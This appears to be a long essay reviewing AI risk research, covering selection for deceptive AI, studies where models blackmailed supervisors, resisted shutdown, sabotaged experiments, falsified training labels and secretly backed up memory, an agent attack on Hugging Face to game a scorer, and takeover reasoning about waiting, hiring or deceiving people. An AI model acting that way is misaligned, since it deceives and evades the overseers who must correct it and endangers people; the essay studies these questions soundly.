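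If deceiving people adds to fitness, the population ends up both capable and deceptive, even though nobody has chosen deception and people have approved every system. Suppose fitness is the sum of up to 10 points for ability and up to 3 for fooling the evaluators. The best honest system scores 10 and the best deceptive one scores 13. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation. If the two start out equal in number, the ratio reaches about 14 to 1 after ten generations.

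This gives Boudry and Friederich a reason why deception might build up under human control, even if no system is selfish beforehand. The result depends on deception increasing fitness. Boudry argues that it currently lowers fitness, because companies retrain their models when they find what looks like deception. In the example, if evaluators caught a fifth of the deceptive systems and gave them no computing power, the deceptive systems' average score would fall from 13 to 10.4, still higher than the score for honest systems. If they caught a quarter, the average would fall to 9.75, below the honest systems' score.

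Harris suggests rewarding systems for their performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of relying on human judgement. This should help where a computer can check the answer, but many things people want from AI, such as honest advice, can't be checked this way. He also shows that if the harm a system can do has no limit, a catastrophe can occur even at maximum fitness.

The programs in his model don't communicate, and they can't change how they design successors in response to what people or other systems do. Real systems may be able to do both, which could make deception easier to sustain or easier to expose.

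### Alignment as a hedge

In an 1863 article, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would become supreme, but suggested that they would treat us kindly because their existence depends on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to find out when this would be true.

AI systems' dependence on people is not enough by itself to make natural selection favor helpfulness. If one lineage of AI systems makes people richer, those people can afford to support its rivals as well. Only the helpful lineage spends resources on helping, but its rivals share the benefit, so selection works against it.

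Lo and Zhao describe how selection could favour helpful AI systems. They assume that each copy of a system is either aligned, using some of its resources to help people, or self-directed, using all of them to replicate itself. The proportion of aligned copies is heritable. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them, and people prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Selection favours whichever proportion gives the fastest compounded growth, whether or not the systems reason about any of this or care about people.

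A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. In a normal period, which has a probability of 90%, a self-directed copy leaves two copies and an aligned one leaves one. In the other 10% of periods a shared failure destroys everything, and people restore only the aligned copies. A lineage in which a proportion *f* is aligned therefore grows by a factor of 2 − *f* in normal periods and *f* after a failure. Its long-run growth is greatest when

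0.9 × ln(2 − f) + 0.1 × ln(f)

is as large as possible, which happens at *f* = 0.2. Over nine normal periods and one failure, such a lineage grows about 40-fold. A fully aligned lineage stays the same size, and a fully self-directed one dies out.

The hedge works only if self-directed copies rarely recover. In this example, if more than about 18% of them recover after a failure, whether people restore them by mistake or they restore themselves, the best proportion of aligned copies falls to zero. Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in the full model.

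Evolution can also remove the conditions that made alignment advantageous for AI systems. They may develop ways to repair themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a tiny fraction of them. People may stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone else shares the benefit. As fewer people check, fewer AI systems remain aligned, which gives people even less reason to check.

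Partial alignment may not be enough for humans to survive either. In the simplified example, the most successful lineage is still 80% self-directed. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, self-directed activity harms it, and both effects strengthen as the number of AI systems per person rises. Under those assumptions, selection can preserve some helpful behaviour while the human population shrinks. If AI can grow without human help, humans can go extinct. If it can't, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI systems, which limits the harm they do and prevents them from driving humanity to extinction. The parasites Boudry describes rarely wipe out their hosts for much the same reason.

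People could also favour alignment by restricting any system they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao find that honest compliance wins only if the penalties are neither too weak nor too strong. Harsh penalties can backfire because evaluators make mistakes, which can make it worthwhile to put effort into avoiding the penalties. If evaluators wrongly penalise 5% of honest systems but penalise only 2% of systems designed to look honest, the difference hardly matters when the penalty is small, but a very large penalty can make looking honest more advantageous than being honest. If people later lift the restrictions, the resulting alignment gradually erodes unless something else rewards it.

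## Motives learned from human data, and how systems have behaved

Natural selection would need many generations to make AI systems selfish, but a language model could pick up human-like motives in a single training run, because it learns from text written by people who have them. In some situations it might then act as an ambitious or frightened person would.

### How training could produce motives

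Developers train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next word. If it gave the word that actually came next a probability of p, its penalty is

−ln p

which is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Much of the text is about people who want things. When a character in a novel finds out that a colleague plans to ruin him, his next move depends on what he wants and fears, so a model that keeps track of his motives will predict the next page better. Developers don't have to program ambition or a fear of death for a model to learn how people who have them behave.

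*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) attributes AI systems' occasional use of blackmail to the human text they learn from. That text includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt negotiations, in which the stronger side gets its way by threatening something worse. The paper treats blackmail as an extreme case of the same kind of bargain. Because politeness and mutual help are far more common in the text, models are normally cooperative, but they can switch to coercion in situations where people often use it.

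A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Developers then train it further, using examples of good answers and human ratings, to play one character, usually a helpful assistant. The model can still play the others, and it may switch to one of them in a situation unlike anything in this second stage of training.

Reinforcement learning can add motives unrelated to human text. It rewards results, such as a program that passes its tests, and strengthens whatever behaviour produced them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a system that played a boat-racing game by going in circles and crashing into obstacles, because a slightly wrong reward meant this earned a higher score than winning. A more capable system trained this way might learn to pursue high scores by any available means, including deceiving whoever awards them.

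### Machines modelled on the brain

Engineers might instead copy the design of the brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, examined this possibility in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In his account, most of the brain is a general learning system that starts out knowing very little. A smaller part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger, pain and the social instincts. Engineers could reproduce the learning system and supply different drives. Byrnes worries that the result would learn and plan as well as a person but have none of the instincts behind the compassion and guilt that restrain most people.

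Some researchers think AGI would be safer if it copied humans more closely. According to Everitt and colleagues, Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that emulating a whole human brain is probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if the brain belongs to a particularly moral person. David Jilk and others prefer brain-inspired designs to unfamiliar ones because we already know a lot about human drives. Developers could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training.

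Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, disagree. They think an emulated person would have very different abilities and surroundings from the original, and might not stay as moral. They also think a machine only loosely based on the brain could be worse, because it might lack the safeguards that an exact copy would keep. Jilk and his co-authors reply that it will be hard to prove that any kind of AGI is safe, so the lack of a proof doesn't count especially against theirs.

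Familiar drives would probably be easier to predict, but our experience with them comes from people who each exist as a single copy, think at roughly the same speed and depend on others. No human upbringing has prepared anyone for being able to make a thousand copies of himself. A system with only some human drives would also lose much of this predictability, because what we know about human ambition comes from people who also feel affection, shame and fear of retaliation.

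Everitt and colleagues mention a more modest proposal by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay. Mammals share much of the brain circuitry behind human values, so engineers could start a machine with those shared values and let it learn the details from human behaviour. This wouldn't require copying a brain, but someone would first have to work out what the circuitry does.

### Whether imitating people is safe

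If a machine learned only to imitate people, its human-like motives might be reassuring. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and machines that imitate people better should be less likely to do this.

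Cohen and Hutter (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already proved a version of this. Their imitator starts with no data and queries a human demonstrator about what to do, less often as it learns. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the proof puts an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator in charge.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could turn dangerous. In one of them, Yudkowsky argues that to predict a person well, a machine may need a part that decides what to think about, and that this part would have the goal of predicting accurately. It could predict better with the whole world's resources, so it might try to take them. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's decisions have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest account of its experience is that they affect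 nothing else, so it would have no reason to think it could seize anything. This is a good reply for a system that only predicts, but it is less reassuring for one that also sends emails and runs programs.

The main argument also has weaknesses. Hardly anyone has had a realistic chance at total control, so we don't know what a good imitation of a person would do with one. Cohen and Hutter have a stronger case about extinction, which would kill the ruler's own friends and family, but a permanent dictatorship would also be an existential threat.

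A machine that learns by imitation can be given a carefully chosen person to imitate, but language models learn from millions of authors, including some who write about machines that turn on their makers. In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to identify with a hostile AI it has read about. Cohen and Hutter reject the argument behind the story, and note that Branwen himself considers that argument only plausible enough to discuss.

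The biggest problem is that current models aren't pure imitators. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, say that developers train all the leading language models with reinforcement learning and penalize them for drifting away from what a purely predictive base model would have done. The paper concludes that this penalty can't be relied on to control an advanced system.

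A simple calculation shows one reason for concern. The penalty depends on the average of

ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the base model)

Suppose the base model would take some harmful course of action once in a million tasks. If training makes this action certain and changes nothing else, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. Over a task of 10,000 words, this averages 0.0014 nats per word, which a harmless change of style could easily exceed. A penalty on divergence strong enough to prevent the harm might also prevent most of the useful learning.

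Pure imitation has a practical limit too. A person who works on a project for a year keeps learning, often about things nobody has written down. A machine that did the same would need some way to keep changing itself as it worked. If developers use reinforcement learning for this, the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to the machine.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known experiment on these motives is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers placed 16 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in a simulated company email system. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the scenario that attracted the most attention. Anthropic's model Claude could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the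 affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The problem was not confined to Claude. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that most of the 16 models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options.

At first this looks like instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. The models' explanations support this reading. In one version the assigned goal was to serve American interests, and a typical explanation was that being decommissioned "would end my ability to do so".

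Two details fit less well. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), models sometimes turned to blackmail even when the replacement would have the same goals. A system that cared only about its goal should be nearly indifferent to such a replacement, unless it doubted that the new model would do the job as well. Claude Opus 4 also chose blackmail significantly more often when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning. The paper argues that a system's belief about whether a scenario is real shouldn't change its goals. That is true, but the belief could change the best way to pursue them, because blackmailing a fictional supervisor achieves nothing and may lead the testers to retrain the model.

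The same paper suggests that training teaches models to appease people, and that a model that has learned appeasement instead of real concern for others will turn to coercion when threatened. This would explain why an obedient assistant can behave so badly, but several other theories would also explain it.

### What Anthropic found when it looked for the cause

Anthropic later investigated its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had gaps. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations in which Claude could only talk. When Claude had an email account and its existence was threatened, it fell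 back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

One test of this changed the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 did considerably more harm under randomly chosen names than when the story called it Claude. Its goal and opportunities stayed the same, so the difference probably came from the character it was playing. It still did a lot of harm as Claude, so the name doesn't fully explain the harm.

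In another test, the researchers wrote fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, with no mention of blackmail, and training a model on them reduced misbehaviour. When they combined a larger set of such stories with documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

The experiments show that good stories help. They don't quite establish that science fiction was to blame, as the headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) has it. The bad example could have come from stories about robots, or from the human bargaining that Sornette and his co-authors describe. Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't know which features of their stories matter.

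They also compared ways of training Claude not to misbehave. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. Training Claude to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas matched the best results with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI itself was never under threat in those conversations.

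These results are encouraging for efforts to shape a machine's motives. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. But a model can learn to pass a test without becoming much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

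### Whether models accept being shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a simpler test, without an antagonist or secret information. They asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, they warned the model that its next request would start a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer more questions. By default, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

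The models had conflicting instructions, since nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more than the maths task. The researchers therefore told them to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the researchers explained that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

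Thorstad doubts that this is much evidence of an existential threat. Nothing in the test would have harmed anyone, it was one study of one task, and the persistent resistance came mainly from one model. He also cites work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, who made the instructions even clearer. When they told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

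The DeepMind result is evidence against a strong drive to survive, because a system with such a drive should resist more once it understands that it is about to be wiped. Palisade, however, found that the models it tested did resist more when they learned that they would never run again. The prompts and models differed, so both findings may be correct. Together, they suggest that most of the resistance came from a habit of finishing tasks, though some models may also have a weaker aversion to permanent shutdown.

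A habit of finishing tasks could still be dangerous in a more powerful system, but Thorstad is right that someone has to establish this separately. A model that ignores a badly worded shutdown notice to finish some arithmetic might readily stop if it understood that continuing would kill people.

### The experiments of summer 2026

The newest tests focus more on sabotage and deception than on survival. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put models from six companies into simulated jobs with wide permissions. In one scenario, the model works at an AI laboratory and has objected that an experiment on another AI would remove that AI's ability to withdraw consent, but its managers have overruled it.

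Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of these, it made the experiment appear to succeed while doing nothing, and disclosed this only when a manager asked direct questions. Most of the 11 other models also interfered in some runs, but they nearly always told the team, and only one acted covertly, in a single run.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to grade transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons. The correct label in every case was "non-compliant". When the researchers said that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they said that the opposite label would have this effect, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.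 The transcripts were the same, so the models must have been responding to the expected effect on training.

When the researchers then let the models decline to answer, most Claude models usually did, but they still mislabelled between 4.4% and 26.7% of cases. Models from other companies mislabelled much less often in the original version. This comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about topics that Claude models tend to show concern about, such as mass surveillance and the welfare of AI systems.

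These systems seem to have learned moral motives from people, along with the human tendency to break rules for a good cause. Their motives could be better than a blackmailer's and still make them harder to correct. In one transcript, Opus 4.8 described giving the honest label as "training future versions of me" to stop refusing. A model that falsifies labels for this reason is protecting its current values from being changed by its developers, as instrumental convergence predicts.

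In another simulation, Gemini acted to preserve itself. It had been instructed to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it responded to the shutdown order by making a public backup of its memory files. When its operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the visible request for copies but secretly made another one.

In other cases, the danger came from models obeying harmful requests. When a fictional company founder asked models to help him hide a suspicious payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. With only 20 runs, however, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

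### The objection that the tests are contrived

Critics can fairly say that the researchers designed these scenarios to produce bad behaviour, and Lynch and colleagues openly say that they adjusted them until they found failures. Few AI systems at real companies would find evidence of an affair on the afternoon of their shutdown and have no other way to prevent it. We therefore can't infer much from the percentages about how often a system would misbehave in an ordinary office.

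The models may also know they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model. Perhaps it was playing the part it thought the story called for. The Next Web (2026) argues that the harm is the same even if a system is only role-playing. That is true if the system would act the same way with real access, but a system that does harm only when it recognises a fiction would be much less worrying.

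Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they recognise a test. Opus 4 blackmailed more when it treated the scenario as real. Lynch and colleagues also report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated, the model's blackmail rate on the original test rose from 0% to about 7%. This makes the recent perfect scores less reassuring, although 7% is still far below the rate for Opus 4.

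The best reply is that AI systems have done similar things in situations that nobody designed to test their character. A volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research examine what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, although they recognised that it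 was outside their assigned tasks.

The trouble usually started when agents received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to get a passing score by cheating. Before they attacked Hugging Face, they had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

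Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how wrong she had been about the agents' motives before she joined the investigation, and says she had not expected them to make sacrifices. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, often after others had put pressure on them "in a very human way". In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader asked for the name of one agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour it.

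The sacrifices were perhaps smaller than they sound, because some of the volunteers already believed that the scorer would disqualify them and so had little to lose. But Cotra reports that agents were often keen to help even when it didn't benefit their own task, which is hard to explain if each one cared only about its own score.

Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her judgement, and it depends on how one measures the distance. A commenter on her essay offered a simpler reading, in which the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. The two readings are compatible, because an agent that attacks another company to pass a test is dangerous even if it has no further ambitions. Nothing in the evidence suggests that these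 agents were trying to rule anyone.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important was removed without disclosure. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations call for different remedies. Better stories and a broader education might fix motives that come from human text, but they would do less about a system that has learned to maximize its score. If the problem is instrumental reasoning, a more capable planner could become more dangerous even with a harmless goal. The table compares what each explanation predicts in situations researchers have observed.

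| Situation | Imitation of people or characters | Instrumental reasoning | Reward-seeking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement has the same goals | May resist, as a threatened character would | Little reason to resist | Resists only if that earned reward before | Some models still used blackmail |
| The AI has a different name | Behaviour can change | No change | No change | More sabotage when the AI wasn't called Claude |
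| Training adds stories about good AI | Behaviour improves | Little change unless its goals change | Little change | Less blackmail |
| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Depends on the character | Resists if shutdown blocks its goal | Complies if training rewarded obedience | Resistance nearly disappeared |
| An honest pass is impossible | Gives up or cheats, as people do | Depends on whether the goal is the work or the pass | Targets the scorer | Many agents targeted the scorer |

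The change of name is the best evidence for distinguishing the explanations, because it left the goal and the rewards unchanged. It suggests that imitation explains much of the blackmail. The shutdown tests are evidence against a strong survival motive of any kind. The Hugging Face attack looks most like reward-seeking, with teamwork that the agents may have learned from people.

The same act can have more than one explanation. People reason instrumentally too, so a model that imitates a cornered schemer will also produce instrumental reasoning. If it then carries out the plan, it makes little difference to the victim whether the imitation or the reasoning came first. Reward-seeking can also lead to other kinds of misalignment. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a 2025 experiment on models that had learned to cheat for rewards, in which up to 70% of this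 wider misalignment survived standard safety training.

A further experiment could help explain the Hugging Face case. Researchers could give agents the same impossible tasks, but tell some of them that nobody will record their scores. If those agents left the scorer alone, the motive was the score. If they attacked it anyway, they had probably learned cheating as a habit. Training records would help even more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning. Only the companies have these records, so outsiders would need their help.

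## Whether a hostile system could do without people

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that people had built and could switch off. Any system whose aims conflicted with ours would at first run on such computers too. Some critics argue that it would always depend on people, because even an extremely intelligent machine may be unable to keep itself running.

### Intelligence and competence

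Blair Fix made this argument in 2023 on his blog, Economics from the Top Down. He writes that evolution selects for competence, meaning the ability to survive and reproduce, rather than intelligence. Most competence involves no understanding. Viruses take over cells without knowing the genetic code, and people digest breakfast without knowing how. These abilities came from billions of years of trial and error, and Fix thinks we overlook them because we never had to learn them.

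He then argues that an AI depends on people to run the electricity grid and repair its hardware. If they stopped doing both, he thinks ChatGPT would last a few seconds. He expects that a machine able to survive without people would have to evolve, perhaps from an artificial cell over a billion years. Until then, he puts the existential risk from AI at "precisely zero", because people can always unplug it.

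Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech makes a related objection in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He criticizes what he calls the fallacy of omnipotence, the assumption that a superior intelligence would have unlimited power over the physical world.

Both are right to reject stories in which a computer takes over the world just by thinking. But competence can come from sources other than evolution. Birds fly without any theory of aerodynamics, but people who had some theory built aeroplanes far faster than evolution produced birds. Fix also gave driving as an example of a basic skill that machines struggle to copy, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers.

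A hostile system could also depend on people without being weak. Stalin relied on farmers, cooks and guards, who did their jobs because he paid them or because they were afraid of him. Dependence would put a hostile system in serious danger only if the people it relied on knew what it was doing and could refuse together.

### What one data centre needs

Colossus 2, the 946-megawatt site, depends on a long chain of work that happens elsewhere. The table gives the main links.

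| Need | Work that people do now | Why it is hard to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run and repair power stations and lines | Faults are unpredictable and spread over a large area |
| Buildings and cooling | Construct and maintain them | Repairs differ from one building to the next |
| New chips | Purify quartz, make silicon wafers and etch circuits on them | Much of the knowledge is unwritten |
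| Raw materials | Dig mines and cut timber | Each site needs somebody there |
| Transport and communications | Unload lorries and replace cables | Some cables run up poles or through crawl spaces |

Some of these needs are more urgent than others. The site would stop at once without electricity, but it could run for years without new chips. If 10% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years, and 12% after 20. A system that controlled its own power supply would therefore have time to solve the other problems.

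The chips might take all of that time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. Ajeya Cotra of METR replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a capable enough system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

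Fix's objection would no longer apply once there was what Cotra calls a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots, mines and power stations, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every person died. The systems would need robots in place as well as the ability to do the work. If people still repaired the power stations, a system that knew how to do the repairs might have no robots there when it needed them.

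She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Thirty million people are only about one in 270 of the world's population, so a system could depend completely on people without needing most of them. This limits how much protection that dependence offers.

### Robots in late 2026

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about robots.

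Factories now make humanoid robots in large numbers, but estimates for the first half of 2026 vary. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a figure of just over 22,000. *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (City News Service, 2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC, more than five times as many as a year earlier, at an average price of about $30,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claims over 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

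The lower figures have some independent support. AgiBot, the largest maker, says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months, or 43.1% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies a world total of about 22,500. The industry body may be using a looser definition of a humanoid.

Some of the robots are learning jobs in AI's own supply chain. At a trade fair in Shanghai in autumn 2026, manufacturers showed machines plugging memory cards into running servers and fitting optical parts with millimetre precision. One of these systems, which uses robotic arms, already works in a local factory. However, a trade fair shows robots at their best, and industry insiders quoted in Global Times warn that large-scale production isn't the same as steady commercial use. Shanghai aims to have only 8,000 humanoids on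 production lines by 2028.

Lee has two main doubts about robots. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and matching this is much harder for robots than dancing. Robots also wear out. A prototype may need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Cotra thinks poor control software is a bigger obstacle than poor bodies, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

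A rough calculation shows how much durability matters. Suppose manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, and that 30 million robots could replace the people who sustain AI. If the robots never wear out, there are enough in 2035. If each one lasts only a week, keeping 30 million working takes 1.56 billion new robots a year, which factories reach in 2041. The delay is only six years, even for such poor robots, because output grows so quickly. Lee's best reply is that the doubling may not last. In about 2020, he visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

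He also expects firms to prefer a cheap machine bolted to the floor, with a person to bring it parts, over a humanoid that does both jobs. Automation would then stall at 95% or 99% of the work. The remaining people could be essential for decades because replacing them wouldn't be worth the money.

### Waiting for the robots

If people are building what a hostile system needs anyway, it may not have to do anything yet. *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, describes an extreme version of this scenario, though Stock doesn't expect it to happen. A superintelligence spends a century being helpful. People build it power stations, chip factories and robots, and forget how to live without them. Then it switches itself off everywhere at once. Stock thinks 95% of people would die within months, after which the machines could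 restart and hunt down the rest.

The plan has some flaws. Five per cent of today's population is 400 million people, and some of them would know how to farm. Power stations and robots also decay when nobody maintains them, so a system that had switched everything off might have trouble restarting it.

A hostile system that waited a century to attack would also risk being detected, retrained or replaced first. If the chance of this were 5% each year, the system would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, but only a 0.6% chance of lasting 100. Suppose that an attack would succeed 10% of the time now and 80% of the time in ten years, once robots are widespread. Waiting ten years would then give the system a 48% chance of success (0.6 × 0.8), while waiting a century would give it at most 0.6%, which is worse than attacking now.

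Frequent replacement therefore makes waiting less attractive to a system, although it might also push the system to act early, when it is more likely to fail. Waiting becomes more attractive if the system expects its successors to share its aims, since they could continue to wait. This possibility isn't far-fetched, because Claude models have falsified labels when they were told this would affect the values of later models.

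The system also would not have to be brilliant. In the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. But even a million copies in a data centre cannot do physical work without robots, so the argument is much stronger once those robots exist.

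### Getting people to do the work

Until then, a system would need human help. It could persuade people, pay them or deceive them.

The best evidence on persuasion is a June 2026 preprint by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

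The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. After losing, 43 of them spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
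| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views shifted, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

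In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of this wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had also volunteered to talk to strangers by text. Nobody asked them to do anything risky or wrong, and giving away 21p of a bonus is a much smaller act than helping a hostile system against humanity.

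Open recruitment would be a poor strategy in any case. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help a hostile machine, approaching ten million people would yield 1,000 helpers and 9,999,000 others who could report it. An ordinary job offer would be much safer, because employees who never meet their boss may not care who the boss is, and regular wages would still motivate them after five months.

The money could come from theft. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a system might break into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the stolen money to hire people. AI models have already broken into real organisations during tests. The UK AI Security Institute also runs simulated network attacks, and The Next Web reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had sometimes attacked targets outside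 its assignment. But keeping stolen money is harder than breaking into a bank, and a project the size of a chip factory would need suppliers, permits and inspections for years.

### What RAND found

A system could do us great harm without replacing us. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would have that goal. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. Vermeer summarises the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

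- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Pathogens.** The team thought extinction plausible but very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
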